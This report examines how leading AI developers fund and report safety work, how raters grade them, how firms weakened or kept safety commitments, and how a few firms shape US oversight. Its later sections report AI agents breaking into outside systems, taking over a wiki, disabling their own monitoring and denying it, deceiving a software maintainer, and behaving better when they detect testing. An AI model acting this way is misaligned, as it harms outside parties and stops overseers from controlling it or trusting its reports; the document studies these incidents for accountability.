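Company accounts rarely show how much a developer spends on safety, because they usually combine safety research with other research and leave out the sales a firm loses by delaying a launch. Safety headcounts depend on job titles. An engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards may count as one safety employee or as none, and a firm can raise its reported headcount by renaming a team.

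Safety researchers can get more computing power even as their share of it falls. For example, 10% of 100,000 chips is 10,000, while 5% of 400,000 is 20,000. The smaller share may still be worrying if work on the other 380,000 chips makes models more dangerous faster than the researchers can study them.

Counts of published papers depend on openness as well as effort. A firm that keeps its findings secret scores zero, and firms have a motive to do that or to leave the research to others because, as Trout points out, the benefits of safety research spill over to rivals. Even a complete count of the research would measure effort, not results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now detect more often when they are being tested, so the same testing budget may provide less assurance than it did.

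### What the firms disclose

The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine developers in April 2026, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and the Chinese firm Z.ai. The institute asked for the number of technical staff on each safety research team. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people work on them.

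The table combines the survey with the institute's other evidence. "Unknown" means the institute's evidence contains no figure, and "none found" means its researchers found no grant programme.

| Developer | Technical safety staff | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 (outside count) | Money for outside safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | 46 | Total unknown; usually $1,000 of free model use per approved researcher (disclosed) |
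| Google DeepMind | Unknown | 40 | $5 million to $15 million a year (estimated) |
| OpenAI | Unknown | 28 | $7.5 million to one fund (disclosed) |
| Meta | Unknown | 9 | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | 4 | None found |
| Z.ai | 10 or more (disclosed) | 0 | None found |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Unknown | 0 | None found |

The paper counts come from a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025 and the institute then extended. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. It leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), so it misses some work that makes models both safer and more useful.

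The three leaders produced 114 of the 127 papers. As their businesses grew, Anthropic's annual output rose from 7 papers in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9. OpenAI's count may omit some of its research because the company has also posted unfinished work on a blog since December 2025.

The grants are small compared with the firms' sales. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in that much in under two hours. Google DeepMind's figure is less certain, since the institute took it from another organisation's website. Developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral help outside researchers by publishing their models' parameters, which lets the researchers study the models directly.

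The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed a much larger sum, $25 billion, to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes safety testing and industry standards. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. It has not told the institute how much will go to each cause, so the safety share could be most of the money or a small part of it.

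### Computing power and the 2023 pledge

The share of computing power that each of the nine firms gives to safety is unknown, and the institute's survey has no question about it. The 5% in Gan's race model is an assumption. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does check whether developers disclose how they divide computing power among the teams that build and release a model. It found that computing power for training was among the subjects on which firms disclosed least.

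In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and journalists reported that it had never received the promised share.

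The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 2.5% of the total three years later. A useful pledge would cover a share of each year's computing power, define which work counts, and let an outsider check the records.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

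The Future of Life Institute publishes its index to create "reputational pressure" that offsets competitive pressure. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, uses evidence up to 3 June and 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities before release.
- Current harms, such as results on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks.
- Existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people.
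- Governance, such as legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing, such as publishing the standing instructions given to a model.

Seven academics and governance specialists graded the firms, each covering the areas they knew best. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models described earlier. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades for each of the six areas, then averaged those results to get an overall score on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

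| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Highest grade in any area, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- |

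OpenAI's lower grade may reflect a very small change, because a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is larger, but it may have several causes. The company did not return the survey this time, and the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms area. xAI got an F in that area, and reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children.

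The overall score gives a firm's openness as much weight as its plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade any firm received in that category. Reviewers also found that none of the nine firms had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being assessed. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

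Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than they measure safety. A firm can gain credit for answering the institute's survey or for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates developers' safety frameworks by a public method. It examines how a firm identifies risks, what level of risk triggers action, what safeguards follow, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute has its own reviewers grade frameworks, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Agreement between the two raters is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately.

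### Stanford's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much a company discloses. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Some indicators concern safety, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release, while others cover training data, water use and the number of users. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41.

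| Group | Companies | Average score | Points lost since 2024, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 | None given |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 | Mistral 37 |

The fall is partly due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators and set stricter requirements for several others. Some firms also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though its overall score was high.

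Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, the researchers compiled reports for the other six, and the companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not write one, but it received credit for nearly everything OpenAI disclosed and for other items as well. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

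The models in this edition include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3. Their developers have since replaced all three, so the scores are better evidence of how companies behaved in 2025 than of what they disclose now.

### What the firms and the raters dispute

The Future of Life Institute argues that outside testers are less independent when a developer pays them. Google DeepMind replied in the survey that it pays testers to compensate them fairly, and that payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI said it gives testers free use of its models for the tests and does not regard this as a financial incentive. It listed the American and British government institutes and the research organisation METR as testers with no financial ties to it. These replies answer the charge that firms buy particular results, but a tester hoping for another contract could still be reluctant to embarrass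 a client.

Firms also dispute which tests they should run. The survey asks whether they gave a model extra training in dangerous tasks, such as designing cyberattacks, to find out how harmful it could become. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. Because it does not release GPT-5.5's parameters, it instead tested a version of that model without the usual refusals. That distinction is reasonable, but a rater that only counted tests would miss it.

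A firm may also do more than it publishes. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very powerful AI under control but hasn't published it because the field is changing quickly and solutions remain uncertain. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Firms can fill the gaps by answering its survey, but the institute can't check their answers. Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, reported having every emergency measure on the survey's list, including a live drill in the past year.

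The Stanford team lets companies clarify their practices and add disclosures before it publishes their scores. This makes the scores fairer to companies that take part, but it also means they partly measure cooperation.

### Whether larger firms score better

The market leaders score higher on the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six firms. Among those six, Meta and xAI average 0.99, the three Chinese firms average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European firm, scores 0.33. The three leaders rank in the same order on the index as in Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending at the end of 2025.

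This is unlikely to be luck. There are 84 ways to pick three firms out of nine, so if grades were unrelated to market position, the three leaders would take the top three places one time in 84.

The pattern is weaker by other measures of size. ChatGPT has more than four times as many monthly users as Claude, yet OpenAI scores lower than Anthropic. Meta is far larger and older than Anthropic but has half its score, so money alone does not produce good grades. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, while Meta got a D- after a jury returned a $375 million verdict against it in a case about children's safety.

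In Stanford's index, by contrast, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs score far above the market leaders, despite their small shares of the model market. The leaders are in the same group as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to seek high ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that each company's own priorities matter more than incentives across the industry.

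Even where the leaders do score better, their market position may not be the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI stated commitments to safety from the start, before either had many customers. A reputation for care may have helped Anthropic win business customers, in which case the good practice came before the market position. The leaders also build the most capable models, which need more testing, and they have more staff to write the documents that raters read. National rules matter too, and the institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades largely to Chinese regulation. A researcher cannot separate all these explanations with only nine firms, hardly any two of which differ in just one respect.

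A larger sample of firms would still not settle whether concentration itself makes developers more careful, because all of them compete in the same industry. Tracking the same firms as the market changes would help, but the institute has published only four editions of its index and Stanford only three of its own, and both have changed their indicators between editions.

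## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

Since 2024, the leading developers have weakened written promises, shortened tests and overlooked warnings. They have also stopped training runs, kept powerful models from most of their customers and published test results that made their products look bad. Caution had disadvantages for the developer in each case, so these decisions can show priorities that don't appear in ratings of published documents.

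The cases show that safety and speed conflict inside these firms, but not how a less concentrated industry would have behaved. They also overrepresent decisions that favored speed, because outsiders hear about a shortened test when an employee complains but may never learn that a firm quietly held a model back for a month.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public promise that the firm would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

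Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the firm plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

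Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little, and no company could reach the highest security levels alone. It also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

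Commercial pressure may also explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training. Its sales were growing very quickly, it listed its shares later the same year, and investors would not welcome such a promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before rivals had tested it. It kept the safeguards it had managed to introduce "at reasonable costs" and made the expensive ones conditional. Both explanations predict that pattern, and both may be true.

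Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace the clause to the first version of the policy, where it covered only an extreme emergency. The second version widened it to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

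Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that the firm would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. But Williams and Freund worry that other firms will weaken their promises too, without adopting the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside its change. They think a firm that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

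Anthropic's remaining promises depend on where its rivals stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
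| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover the situation the industry is most likely to be in, where several firms are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

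The promise about a clear lead is the closest thing in these documents to a statement of how a developer would act with less competition, and it supports the concern about racing. But it would rarely apply, because firms only a few months apart will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is close to having "highly capable" AI. That term means roughly that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or had helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has also just withdrawn an earlier promise, so it might not keep this one.

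Smaller revisions have both loosened and tightened safety policies. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that those safeguards had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's refusals, not from a few employees stealing it. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the firm had to meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the firm's public mission, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July, it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to the unredacted reports and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees.

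### When a rival releases something dangerous

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer."

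Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Criminals can use the rival's model instead, so weakening OpenAI's safeguards might add little danger. By that reasoning, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 51%. If other developers reasoned the same way, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry, even if every other firm still blocked more than the worst one. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, but it must announce a change, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

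Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some of its safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one firm adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Google's wording was looser than OpenAI's and didn't list conditions it had to meet before it could weaken its safeguards.

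The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will give the rest this excuse. If each rival had a 10% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19% with two rivals and 57% with eight. This is only a limited argument for concentration, because the careless developer doesn't have to be a market leader, and several makers of open-weight models are only months behind.

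OpenAI gave no sign of using the clause in 2026 and instead tightened its safeguards. But the 2025 revision immediately replaced mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation with a voluntary consideration, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion needs solutions across society and falls outside its definition of severe harm. Dropping a mandatory test also removes a possible cause of delay.

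### Shorter tests and late reports

Employees provided most of the early evidence about release decisions. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but does not prove, that it wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements.

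Jan Leike, who had complained that his safety team lacked computing power, also wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who leave a firm in protest are not a random sample of its staff, and speed was not always their main complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that Suchir Balaji left OpenAI because he thought that it was breaking copyright law and that chatbots like ChatGPT did more harm than good. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The rebuke gave staff who saw it some reason not to voice their own concerns.

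In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that testers had days to do their work, down from months. Competition is one possible explanation. Another is automation, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower "deep dives", such as trials with human experts, happen when an internal safety committee requests them.

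Automation can't replace all the slow tests. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Because passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Rapid releases therefore weaken even a well-funded testing programme.

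Some developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on the firms' own definitions of "experimental" and "frontier", and a firm in a hurry can choose definitions that suit it.

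OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model so far, was much more timely. It published *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before the release and *Safety overview* (2026) on release day. Disputes over staffing have changed less. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

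### Delays and restricted releases

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest example of a safety framework slowing a developer down. In early July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. A Critical model needs extra safeguards during development, not only before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had those safeguards.

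OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and kept many smaller jobs offline until it had moved them to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, and Astra went on sale on 3 September.

OpenAI also added a system that monitors its models during training and tests, using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a set of tests occupies 10,000 chips, monitoring takes roughly another 2,000. This is less than the fifth of all computing power that some press accounts implied, but it still takes chips away from other work for as long as it runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.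 Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Saving computing power would have been another reason not to monitor it.

OpenAI said it slowed down to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. The breach gave it other reasons, since it had to repair its systems anyway and the public was watching. The two-week delay was also short compared with the months that separate the leading developers from their followers. Still, OpenAI accepted a delay it could have tried to avoid by rating Astra lower. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some experts think OpenAI had been too slow to apply the higher rating, since the models behind the Hugging Face attack may already have crossed its own red lines.

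The framework was not ready for Astra either. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the company was still rewriting it in August 2026.

Developers have also limited who can use a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, giving up sales to everyone else. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws. A restricted release can have commercial benefits, because scarcity can make a product more attractive and please the customers who get access. But those benefits don't explain why OpenAI would accept safeguards that it warned would interrupt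 ordinary Astra users.

Both firms have published results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of one set of tests. The figure appeared in a post promoting Astra, which made no such attempts, so disclosing it also helped OpenAI market the newer model. OpenAI's finding about Astra itself is stronger evidence of candour. It concluded that the model's written reasoning, which it partly relies on for monitoring, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before (Fortune, 2026).

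A developer that discloses more about its agents' misbehaviour can look less safe than its rivals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases of AI agents misbehaving, mostly in real use, that METR found in public documents. Anthropic's own safety reports supplied 21 of them, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI post supplied the other three. These counts depend on what each company published, so they don't show how much more often one company's agents misbehave than another's. If customers or regulators read them that way, companies that disclose more would be at a competitive disadvantage.

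Developers still largely decide for themselves whether outsiders test a model before launch. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if its trust asks for one, or if the model meets the company's demanding definition of highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Both firms use outside testers, but under pressure they could use fewer without breaking their own rules.

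### How quickly OpenAI disclosed its agents' misbehaviour

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The staff on call may simply have misjudged the danger, or they may also have been reluctant to interrupt expensive work. An outsider could not tell which.

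OpenAI disclosed the breach fairly promptly, in the same month, but the rest of the information came out slowly and often through other people. On 3 August, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's investigators had found more incidents. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach later in August. Fortune (2026) highlighted the report's finding that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to attempt a task that might be impossible.

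The report was incomplete. On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

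In a statement covered in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the wiki incident similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The second point has some merit, because nobody had agreed what a developer should report when an agent misbehaves without stealing data or causing serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, which means they knew before the company released Astra, one day before the researchers published. A wish to protect the launch would explain the silence just as well as the lack of a standard does, though the timing alone can't prove that this was the motive.

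Disclosure then became more systematic. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months late, and the Australian government heard only in September about a June breach of its Medicare data portal. Some of the delay is understandable, since investigators had to search old logs, but that doesn't excuse the delay in disclosing cases OpenAI already knew about.

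Besides changing its reporting, OpenAI isolated risky tests more strictly from the internet, monitored more of them and told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a firm reason to let the test run. The new defences have had failures too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

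### A test outside the companies

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests. Anthropic made its disclosure after OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both firms later found their incidents had gone further than they first said.

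One serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. The model acted against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October it published a detailed account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

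Three months is slow for a warning to other testers, but the account included experiments that took time. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that Anthropic's training had improved. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being observed.

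The British institute sells no models and had no launch date to meet, yet it also let a dangerous test reach the outside world by leaving the internet connection on. Competition can make such failures more likely by rewarding haste, but this case shows that they can happen without it. A merger between leading developers, or a slower race, would not by itself have prevented the institute's mistake.

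## How a few large firms shape the rules they work under

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written that some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A law that bound every developer would take away that excuse. But the officials who would write it learn much of what they know about advanced AI from these firms.

### How concentration can turn into influence

Lobbying is easier to organise in a concentrated industry. Suppose a proposed rule would cost developers $1 billion in total. A firm with 40% of the market would lose $400 million, so it could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule even if nobody helped. If a hundred firms shared the market equally, each would lose $10 million and would rather let the others pay for lobbyists. Large firms can also gain from lobbying for a rule, if complying costs a small rival as much as it costs them.

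Developers also employ many of the people who know how to test an AI model, and only they can give an inspector access to an unreleased one. Cofone's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes a summit at which company executives sat beside heads of government and proposed sharing some oversight duties with them. It recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

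Independent experts may also depend on the firms. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler criticises the White House for ignoring who controls AI. Brookings, which published the article, discloses below it that Google, Amazon and Meta are donors. The donations didn't prevent this criticism, but nobody can tell how many other articles they might have discouraged.

Governments are also customers of these firms. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency that has built its work around one model may hesitate to punish the supplier. Having four suppliers reduces that problem, which is an argument for keeping the market open.

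Finally, it is easier for a government to deal with a few firms than with many. An official can invite every leading American developer to one meeting and get an agreement within weeks. That could help a government introduce a common rule quickly, but smaller developers that aren't at the meeting can't object to it.

### Telling influence from honest advice

A firm's advice can be correct even when it serves the firm's interests, so self-interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss the advice. A developer that calls a test useless may be trying to save money, but it may also be right.

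Dated drafts and meeting records would show what officials changed and whom they had just spoken to. It would also help to know whether experts with no financial stake agreed with the firm. A firm's advice is more credible when it goes against the firm's interests, such as when a developer asks for a rule that would delay its best product. It is less credible if the firm changes its mind when its market position changes, or tells legislators one thing and the public another.

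Some of this evidence exists for the United States in 2026, because drafts leaked and officials talked to reporters.

### Testing agreements and a cancelled signing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what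 the models can do.

This is much better access than the outside raters of safety practices get. But it depends on agreements with the firms, and the firms decide whether to make any improvements after a test.

The White House wanted a more formal process after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. It drafted an executive order under which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release, so they could find and fix security flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) would lead the classified tests to determine which models were covered. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

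The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a former White House AI and crypto adviser, telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, according to TechRound's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks Just Reminded Everyone Who Really Runs US Tech*.

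Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the revision shortened the requested early access from 90 days to a month.

The timing suggests that the callers influenced the result, but there was also a practical case for a shorter review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. At that rate, evaluators would have about six models to examine at once if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. Because the callers objected in private, outsiders can't tell whether this argument or a less respectable one persuaded the president.

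The industry was also divided, with some company leaders flying in to support an order that others wanted to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies called for compulsory testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*. The article praises the order for creating a government benchmark that a compulsory system could use later, but faults the administration for not making review binding.

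*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution. The government also overruled a leading developer when it used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market for a few weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture. But when officials decide case by case, firms have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them, and large firms can do that more easily than small ones.

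### The unpublished review framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the review. On 4 August they presented the resulting framework at the White House to companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also attended, but that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

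Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who uses it.

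Another reported term limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's staff might have to stop using the model or use it less. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which many earlier proposals left out.

Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A bank, for example, may pick a model that officials have reviewed over an equally safe one that they haven't. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review.

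Excluding open-weight models could also help them. The best one is about three months behind the leading closed models, so a 30-day wait for closed models alone would remove about a third of their lead. Nobody yet knows whether customers care more about approval or speed. The exclusion also leaves a large safety gap, because it exempts the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

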